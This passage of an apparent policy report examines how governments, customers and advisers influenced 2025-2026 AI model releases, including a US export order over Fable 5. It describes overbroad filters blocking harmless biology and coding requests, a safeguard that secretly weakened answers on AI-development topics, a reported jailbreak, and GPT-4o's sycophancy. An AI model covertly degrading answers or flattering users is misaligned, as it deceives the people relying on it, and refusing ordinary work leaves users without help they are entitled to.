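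It is less clear whether Amazon volunteered the warning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites Politico's source as saying the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which did not name them or describe what they had found. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then called a meeting of top White House officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

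Jassy's call probably triggered the order, but it is unclear whether he wanted or expected a shutdown. Amazon stood to lose from one because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, said of the order, "It wasn't based on a phone call". He attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Both accounts could be true if the call prompted the evaluation, but the order came less than two days after the call, so the evaluation would have been quick.

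It is also unclear who did that evaluation. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, which is elsewhere in the department. He also said the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The Financial Times' sources said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch only days before its release. CAISI is the obvious candidate, though the sources did not name it. Public records show that CAISI worked on safeguards after the order, but there is no public evidence that it or any other technical agency checked Amazon's finding before Lutnick signed the letter.

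In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick on June 18 for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of everyone who had helped prepare them. They also asked whether the department had held other companies' models to the same standard.

### Whether officials tried to stop the launch

The National Security Agency came closest to trying to stop Fable's release. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing the administration to impose emergency export controls before Fable came out. The agency reportedly objected to who had access to Mythos, including the South Korean company, not to a flaw in Fable's safeguards.

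Anthropic seems not to have heard about this. A source close to the company told Axios that it had given the government the June 9 date several times and that nobody had objected. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report published by iTnews, a person close to Anthropic said that the government had approved the release. "Approved" may be too strong, since the White House insists that labs don't need its permission. But one agency could have been lobbying for controls while another tested the model and raised no objection. On the available evidence, some officials wanted to restrict Anthropic's models before the launch, but nobody asked the company to cancel it.

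On June 12, after Fable's launch, the government asked Anthropic to withdraw it. According to Anthropic's side, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Officials said they had spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to act. David Sacks, who was still advising the White House, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

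Both sides therefore agree that Anthropic turned down a request before it received an order. But Anthropic had little real choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it. Security experts told the Financial Times that a fix would take weeks of research, and Anthropic needed more than two weeks to build a new safeguard and get the controls lifted.

### The dispute over the danger

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave people nothing they could not already get. It tried to reproduce Amazon's results with weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic also stressed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

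Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but outside experts largely agreed with it. On June 14, more than 80 security executives and specialists, including people from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was far out of proportion. According to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks beyond those that other public models also posed.

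In the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through someone else. He did not connect that risk to Amazon's finding. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish why they suspected this. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

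Officials had a stronger argument than the letter suggests. Fable was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public, so only the safeguards kept ordinary users from its full hacking ability. Anthropic had also said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Officials who learned of one successful bypass two days after launch might reasonably have wondered what else the testers had missed. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access or starting a fix.

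That argument supports asking for a pause for checks, but not a rule that applies only to foreigners. Criminals in the United States could have used the same jailbreak, and allied governments lost a tool for defending their networks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose.

Lutnick may have chosen export controls because they were available. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that he used an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence. The regulation he cited covers military-intelligence uses in a defined group of countries, yet he applied the restriction to foreign nationals in general. Access inside the United States also counts as an export only if it "releases" technology to a foreign person. Fable's users get answers to their prompts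 but never see the model's weights or source code, and the bureau has treated comparable cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing. That argument is hard to sustain because the bureau has said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, challenged the directive in court on June 23, a week before Lutnick lifted it. By then Anthropic had already complied, taking the models down within five hours of receiving the directive.

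### What Anthropic changed to get the models back

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safeguard classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's apparent praise for the old safeguards conflicts with the government's supposed reason for the order, which was that those safeguards were weak.

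The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably innocent, and users had complained. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak only exposed routine defensive work, its customers now put up with more false alarms for very little extra safety, but if the officials were right to worry, the classifier closed a gap in a dangerous model's safeguards. CAISI has published nothing that would help outsiders judge who was right.

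The models came back in stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, although other agencies had decided it was safe. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable but returned first because the government could choose its users.

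Anthropic also made promises about future models. Lutnick's June 30 letter recorded three, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, lists as finding and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic was more specific:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards.
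- It would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and let them test the repairs.
- It would give government researchers computing power and assign staff to joint work.
- It would help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

These go well beyond repairing one classifier, and the first gives the government more influence over future launches. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter includes no criteria for that decision and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

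Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would measure how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same. If both sides had accepted such a scale in advance, it would have made their disagreement in June more precise, though it would not have settled it.

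### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its planned launch, and Altman met them at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to release the model in stages but did not expect to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

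The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios reported that Lutnick also spoke to Altman on a June 24 call and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Sources cited by Tom's Hardware said Lutnick had warned Altman not to release the model publicly without the agencies' approval. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos. OpenAI said the model fell short of its own "Critical" level for hacking.

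On June 26, OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies, which it did not name. Altman had told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), referred more vaguely to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Approving each customer would give the government a veto over who gets the model, whereas being shown a list would only be consultation.

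OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest route to a general release, but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that political appointees were deciding company by company who could use new models, with no law, process or oversight.

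CAISI kept testing during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 9, after 13 days, the company released all three versions of GPT-5.6 to the public. OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, 2026), but a White House official told Axios that no such permission was "required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026).

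Altman told CNBC (2026) that government testers had found problems, and that OpenAI had fixed some and defended other behaviour as desirable. He said the company had made "many changes" but did not describe any. The preview changed the launch's timing and audience, which is well documented because OpenAI, several news organisations and the White House's own requests all indicate the same cause. The only evidence for changes to the model or its safeguards is Altman's statement. He also had a reason to speak generously of the process, because he expected to go through it again with the next model.

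In the June 26 announcement, OpenAI also said it was phasing the release partly because it was uncertain how people might combine the model with other tools. It might therefore have started with a limited group anyway, but not with a list that the government had to approve.

### Does only compulsion change outcomes?

These cases seem to support the cynical view that labs listen to outsiders only when the outsiders can force them to. The best evidence is from June 12. Anthropic had released Fable after thousands of hours of invited testing, and that day it refused a request to withdraw the model. It then received a letter ordering the withdrawal and took Fable offline before midnight, though the request and the order concerned the same jailbreak.

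Still, the request was a poor test of whether a lab can be persuaded. Anthropic had only hours to respond, received no detailed evidence, and believed the finding was trivial. A lab might turn down a request like that and still act on a well-supported one. Amazon's private warning to Anthropic is also a poor test, because Jassy took it to the government no more than two days after the launch, which left Anthropic little time to act on its own.

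Governments can generally persuade AI labs to fix problems without ordering them to. OpenAI and Anthropic both made their 2025 fixes after government testers reported findings, without being ordered to. Labs can also persuade testers. By Altman's account, OpenAI convinced the testers that some of what they had found in GPT-5.6 was not a problem, or at least kept the behaviour and launched anyway.

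An outsider's power seems to matter a great deal when they want a burdensome change and the lab disagrees. The predictions of GPT-4's forecasters led to no reported delay, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 without Apollo's formal assessment. But OpenAI accepted a launch plan it openly disliked because the government had asked for it.

OpenAI received no order, but two weeks earlier it had watched the government shut down its main rival's best models. One person familiar with the Fable case told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". Kessler made much the same point in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the voluntary route. A request from an official with that power is not really comparable to one from METR. By September, Altman was calling the voluntary review of Astra a productive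 process. *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as saying, "But we of course did it."

Compulsion also has limits. Lutnick could make Anthropic withdraw a model, but improving the classifier took weeks of work by technical staff on both sides. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive might discourage labs from being open with the government about future models. That has not happened so far at the two companies concerned, which both promised or provided more access afterwards. It could still happen at a lab with less to lose from poor relations with the government.

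In the statement announcing the shutdown, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases, though he told Congress he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

The government's power to compel a lab did not make its decision more representative of the people affected. Jassy reached the treasury secretary on the day he raised the problem. The controls on Fable stayed in place for another 16 days after the 80 security experts wrote an open letter. Commercial customers had no notice and no say, according to Spencer Fane. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable when it became unavailable. The European Commission, which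 had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, had to work out what the American export order meant for EU citizens.

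## Customers, launch partners and cloud providers

Commercial customers had no say when the US government suspended Fable 5, but some had used the model before its public release. Labs give selected companies early access to a new model, ask how well it does their work, and quote some of the answers at launch. Unlike red teamers and evaluators, customers can also influence a lab by spending their money elsewhere.

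### How early access works

Labs seem to choose early testers mostly from companies that already build on their models or use them heavily. The early testers of Claude Opus 4.6 included Shopify, whose software runs online shops, and two makers of app-building tools, bolt.new and Lovable, according to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch*. The Bank of New York tested GPT-5.5 in the weeks before the model's April 2026 launch and also had early access to models from OpenAI's rivals, such as Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported.

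Some customers can test a model for much longer before release than evaluators can. Pietro Schirano, chief executive of MagicPath AI, wrote shortly before GPT-5.6's general release that he had been testing it "for months", whereas METR got its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before launch. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026), which quotes Schirano, also reports that many of the most enthusiastic reviews came from OpenAI's own employees and that there was little independent review to compare them with.

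Early customers usually try the model on their own work. Before Fable 5's launch, the payments company Stripe used it to make a change across 50 million lines of code. This took a day, and Stripe estimated that a team would have needed more than two months. The trading firm IMC tested the model on trading analysis with its own questions. A lab would struggle to produce these results alone because it doesn't have Stripe's code or IMC's questions. But these tests measure how useful the model is, so a dangerous model could still do well on them.

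Anthropic put both results in its launch post, followed by "a selection" of customers' comments. GitHub's chief product officer called the model "a real step forward for the developers GitHub serves", in a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*. The customers' comments may well be sincere, but readers can't tell how typical they were, because Anthropic chose both the testers and the quotations.

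Anthropic wrote that not all the feedback on Opus 4.6 was positive, and that early testers "directly inform" which version it ships. If so, customers influence the choice between candidate versions of a model, which many red teamers cannot claim to do. But this is Anthropic's general description of its own practice, and it does not show what customers changed in a particular launch.

### Product feedback and advice on release

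Choosing between two versions of a model is a separate decision from whether to release either one. A customer who reports that a model writes poor code is giving product feedback, and the lab may respond with more training. Advice on release would address whether the model is safe enough for everyone else, which none of the customer results in Anthropic's launch post do. Early customers also have reasons not to recommend a delay, since they may have products waiting for the new model and would lose their head start if a competitor's model came out first.

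Feedback about safeguards falls somewhere in between. OpenAI told users of one limited preview that it wanted to learn whether they could still do normal work under the new safeguards, and that their reports would help it reduce needless blocks and delays before wider release. Customers are well placed to report this because they know when a filter has stopped an innocent task. But they rarely see the attacks that the filter also stops, so their reports will tend to favour looser safeguards, whereas a red teamer's successful jailbreak favours tighter ones. A lab that hears much more from one group than the other may make its safeguards too loose or too tight.

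Companies can also supply evidence of danger. Dyno Therapeutics had unpublished data on candidate parts it had developed for gene therapy. Anthropic used the data to test whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The Mythos models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Anthropic gave the result as one example of why it no longer trusted a narrow filter on biology. Dyno's data therefore helped make the case for a stronger safeguard, though Anthropic does not credit the company with recommending one.

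Labs can't always choose their first customers freely, as the government-approved preview of GPT-5.6 showed. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI did not disclose even what kinds of organisations took part. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying subscribers and developers within days. That leaves little time for early users' findings to delay the wider launch.

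### Project Glasswing

Anthropic was much stricter with Claude Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software, and said it did not plan a general release. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card (its name for a system card) without offering the model commercially.

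Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network equipment maker Cisco; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many partners had already had the model for several weeks.

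Anthropic says it held back the model because it had seen in its own work how good the model was at finding and exploiting flaws. The large companies that received access as a result are not known to have caused that decision. The launch is an example of a lab limiting a model's audience, but it isn't evidence that customers influenced the lab.

Three of the partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, were also cloud providers that sold the model. Once the credits ran out, participants could buy access through them or from Anthropic, at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Cloud providers have reason to be cautious because flaws in their systems could expose many other businesses, but a wider release brings them more sales. Amazon was also an investor in Anthropic. Two months later, it reported a flaw in Fable's safeguards to the government.

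Selling a model does not give a cloud provider control over the model's terms. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required all business customers' traffic to be stored for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. It applied this rule on other companies' platforms as well as its own.

Nine of the eleven outside launch partners were technology companies, and the others were a bank and a software foundation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged on June 2 that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented at first. Anthropic added about 150 organisations, based in more than 15 countries, to the original 50 or so. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

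A good argument for that test is that when a supplier such as Microsoft fixes a flaw in its software, it protects thousands of hospitals that never use the model. But the test favours large organisations over, for example, a water company that has its own ageing control software and may serve a single city. Anthropic itself expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools.

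Organisations outside the first group had few ways to ask to join. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through an existing Anthropic programme, but a planned verification scheme for security professionals had not yet opened. Anthropic did not announce how many had applied or been turned down. Some outsiders accepted the arrangement anyway. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI models, judged the risks credible and wrote, "I can live with that."

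Partners seem to have influenced the programme more than the release. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, faster than people could check and repair them, and Anthropic began shifting its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Anthropic also wrote that conversations with the software industry and governments had informed the expansion. In October it opened a larger verification programme, with three levels of access that security teams could apply for, and moved Glasswing's members into it.

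The original group's exclusive use ended nine weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing, when the company released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it considered strong enough. Customers then had their first chance to object to those safeguards.

### The return of GPT-4o

Users had already shown in 2025 that they could change a decision after launch. On August 7, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most people. Users began complaining almost at once, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they felt they had lost a companion. One Reddit post crediting GPT-4o with helping its author through anxiety and depression received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

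OpenAI gave way within days, though accounts of the timing differ. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reported a reversal within 24 hours. Platformer reported that Altman promised on Sunday, August 10, to bring the model back, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) dated his announcement of its return to the following Tuesday. These may be separate steps in the same reversal. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. OpenAI also raised the limits on GPT-5's reasoning mode and agreed to show users which model was answering them.

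The cause is unusually well documented, and press reports agree with OpenAI's account. OpenAI (2026) later wrote that it had restored GPT-4o after feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" (paying subscribers) who wanted more time to move their work and preferred the old model's warmth. Users therefore changed both when the model was withdrawn and who could still use it.

The protesters were a small part of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and some did both. Users who were happy with GPT-5, or unhappy but silent, had no comparable campaign.

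The protest also shows how a popular demand can conflict with safety. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o partly because it led to less unhealthy emotional reliance. Some of the people who most wanted GPT-4o back may have been those it served worst, although an adult might reasonably resent a company deciding this for them. OpenAI restored the earlier arrangement only in part. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that by late September ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had chosen.

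OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to paying ChatGPT customers for six months after restoring it. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates how much the model mattered to those who had access, if it is a share of all users, since many of them couldn't choose it. TechRadar reported renewed anger, but this time OpenAI went ahead, while keeping versions of the model available to developers. Users had a more lasting influence on later models. OpenAI credited their feedback with shaping the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and the controls for adjusting a model's warmth.

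### Fable 5's hidden restriction and its biology filter

Anthropic reversed a decision even faster in June 2026. Fable 5 had safeguards that visibly passed risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Another safeguard covered requests about building advanced AI, such as those about the infrastructure for training large models. When the system detected one, it deliberately weakened its answer without telling the user. Possible methods included altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and applying a small amount of extra training.

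Anthropic disclosed the covert restriction in a paragraph of Fable's 319-page system card. Within hours of the launch on June 9, researchers and developers objected to it on social media. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai complained that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the critics also included Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, and at least one former Anthropic employee.

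The next day, Anthropic apologised, said "We made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go openly to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust enough to withstand probing. It said a hidden one could be narrower, so it would be ready sooner and catch fewer harmless requests.

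Critics had won disclosure to users, but the restriction remained. Willison (2026) thought it would be much better to drop it entirely. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected on competitive grounds, comparing the policy to Microsoft forbidding developers to build rival software on Windows. Anthropic warned that the visible version of the safeguard might block more harmless requests. Many users would probably accept that inconvenience in exchange for being told about the safeguard.

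The critics could object only because Anthropic had described the safeguard in the system card, and that disclosure led directly to a change in the safeguard. Fable users would have struggled to tell a weakened answer from an ordinary bad one, and Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, so early customers might have tested the model for weeks without noticing.

Fable's biology filter took longer to change. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about ordinary health and education. It estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Instead, people with harmless biology questions got answers from a weaker model so that everyone else could start using Fable.

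On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that reduced these diversions by about 85% in its own tests. Staff had rewritten the rules for what the filter allows, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the filter on new examples. Users could now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and many clinical tasks. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

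It is hard to attribute this change to complaints. When Anthropic launched Fable, it promised to narrow the filter later, and its head of product told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at first (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). User reports may have helped staff decide what to fix, and outside experts commented on the new rules. But Anthropic does not say that users or experts prompted the decision, and it would probably have made some version of the update anyway.

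| Decision | Complaints began | Response | Time taken | What users did not get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of GPT-4o | August 7, 2025 | Model restored for paying users | 1 to 5 days, depending on the account | Permanent access |
| Hidden limit on AI development in Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | Promise to make the limit visible | 1 day | An end to the limit |
| Broad biology filter in Fable 5 | At or soon after launch on June 9, 2026 | About 85% fewer diversions | 59 days from launch, with the model offline for about 19 of them | Professional biology research |

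The speed of each response depended partly on how hard the change was. OpenAI could switch an existing model back on, whereas Anthropic had to retrain a filter so that it still blocked people seeking a biological weapon.

### The watermarking surveys

In these three cases, users mostly wanted things a lab could provide without upsetting many other people. In a dispute over watermarking, though, users were at odds with a wider public. OpenAI had developed a watermark that let a detector recognise ChatGPT's text. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or piece of a word, and the watermark slightly changes those choices, leaving a statistical pattern that readers do not notice. It was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text, according to internal documents seen by the Wall Street Journal.

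The Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had debated the tool for about two years and that it had been ready for about a year. Willison (2024) quotes two surveys from April 2023. In the first, which OpenAI commissioned, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of the ChatGPT users surveyed believed that detection would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

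Labs seldom ask the public and their customers about the same product at the same time, and the results become known even less often. Here the two groups disagreed, and more than a year later OpenAI had not released its ChatGPT detector, which was the outcome the worried users preferred. Staff had been torn between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users, according to passages of the Journal's report reproduced in Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024).

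The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the first survey concerned the idea of a detection tool, while the second asked users to imagine a specific disadvantage against a competitor. Someone could support detection in general and still use a rival product that lacked it. Threatening to use ChatGPT less is also weaker than threatening to leave, and people often don't follow through on what they say in surveys. The fear of false accusations is a concern about harm, which would deserve attention even if nobody had threatened to leave.

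OpenAI gave other reasons. Its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), updated on the day the Journal's story was circulating, described the watermark as accurate but easy to remove by having another model reword the text, or by translating it. The company also worried that the tool could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language, and that even a low error rate would produce many false alarms across a large volume of text. It had put images, audio and video first because it thought they posed greater risks, and said it was still considering the text watermark.

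These objections are substantial. A teacher would want to know how the detector performs on a short, edited essay, and the 99.9% figure does not show that. But an imperfect watermark could catch students who copy an answer without changing it. OpenAI could have weighed that benefit against the harm of false accusations and decided either way. The surveys are consistent with fear of losing users being the deciding factor, but nobody at OpenAI has publicly given that as the reason.

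Willison argued that when several companies offer capable models, watermarking one of them is ineffective and puts its maker at a commercial disadvantage, because a determined cheat will use another. The threat from nearly 30% of users also depended on a rival having no watermark. A requirement that applied to every major lab would therefore have weakened that threat, though people could still have turned to open models.

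### Do labs listen because customers can leave?

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a declining product: exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Wu and Lai both use this distinction to explain the GPT-4o protests. Complaints may carry more weight when a company believes customers will then leave.

GPT-4o is a good example of customers influencing a lab through its revenue. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) linked the model's return to the cancellations, and OpenAI restored it only to paying customers. OpenAI retired the model six months later despite similar complaints, when few people were choosing it and an improved replacement was available. Watermarking is a less certain example, in which the group that could reduce OpenAI's revenue got the result it preferred.

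Fable's hidden restriction fits less well. If it affected 0.03% of traffic, the direct loss of business would have been tiny. But some of its critics were influential, and Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before. The wider danger was that ordinary customers would start to wonder what else the company was weakening without telling them. The fear was still partly about losing customers, but through damage to the company's reputation rather than the departure of the critics themselves.

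The opposing view is that labs listen to users because users find faults that nobody else would. Hundreds of millions of people use a model, often for months, in ways that no test covers. In April 2025, users exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI's tests had missed. Altman later seemed surprised by how attached people were to the model, and the benchmarks used to compare models do not measure attachment. Wu argues that labs should consider users' experience when deciding whether to replace a model, since a technically better successor may lack what people valued in the old one.

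This explains GPT-4o better than it explains Fable. Anthropic had deliberately hidden one restriction and knew that its biology filter was too broad, so it learned from users only how much they minded. Its apology after one day suggests that it had badly misjudged their reaction. But it could have learned the same thing by asking a few outside researchers about the policy before launch, without releasing the model to anyone.

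Customers' power to leave also has limits. Lai and Wu both cite research showing that people find it hard to leave a service once their work or relationships depend on it. A business that has built its product on one model may need months to move to another. People who aren't customers can't leave at all. For example, a teacher who suspects that a student used ChatGPT can't put pressure on OpenAI by cancelling the student's subscription.

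## Professional advisers, advocacy groups and affected workers

A model's release can affect the health and jobs of people who have never used it, and what strangers can do with their voices. Labs hear from some of these people through advisory panels, briefings and early-access programmes. Others complain without being consulted, and a few of them can sue.

### OpenAI's health advisers

OpenAI has two standing groups of health advisers. The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI discusses how ChatGPT and the Sora video app affect people's emotions and mental health, while the Global Physician Network mainly judges ChatGPT's answers.

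OpenAI chose the eight members of its wellness council itself and announced them on October 14, 2025. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* (Belanger, 2025) traced the company's safety efforts to a lawsuit that accused ChatGPT of becoming a teenager's "suicide coach". OpenAI was also under pressure from the Federal Trade Commission, which had opened an inquiry that September, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry*.

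Most of the members are academics who study psychology and technology. None was a specialist in suicide prevention, although a month earlier dozens of such specialists had urged OpenAI to consult people who knew the research and had lived experience. One member, Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, had worked on the problem, and noted in a 2023 study that therapy chatbots detected suicidal behaviour only about half the time. OpenAI's page about the council later listed six members, without Sara Johansen, who founded Stanford's digital mental health clinic, or Andrew Przybylski, who studies human behaviour and technology.

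OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes regular check-ins and recurring meetings on matters such as how ChatGPT should respond in sensitive situations. Before the council formally existed, some members helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to alert parents when a teenager seems to be in distress, and their comments changed the tone of those alerts. This counts as a changed safeguard on the outcome scale, though the only evidence for it is OpenAI's own account.

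OpenAI did not mention pay in the announcement, although Belanger describes the members as experts the company had "hired". It promised to share what came out of the work but did not promise to publish the advice itself. It also kept the final say: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

The physicians have a more routine part in releases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them had recently worked on mental health. They wrote ideal answers to difficult prompts, analysed ChatGPT's answers and rated the safety of different models. OpenAI then worked with the network to build tests that it runs on new models before release. Through these tests, a psychiatrist's view of how to answer a suicidal user can affect later versions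 of ChatGPT without a new consultation.

After OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The reviewers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so OpenAI had to choose a standard where they differed. OpenAI added emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its standard safety tests for future models.

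OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the network's physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 answers by June 2026. Before the release of ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for medical staff, doctors tested it on 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*.

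None of these accounts gives a score below which OpenAI would hold a model back. OpenAI asks the doctors whether an answer is good, and it can act on their judgment much more easily than on an opinion about whether a product should exist. The doctors also don't represent the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about their health each week. Those people didn't choose them, and a patient may want something different from a chatbot than a doctor does.

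### ChatGPT's adult mode
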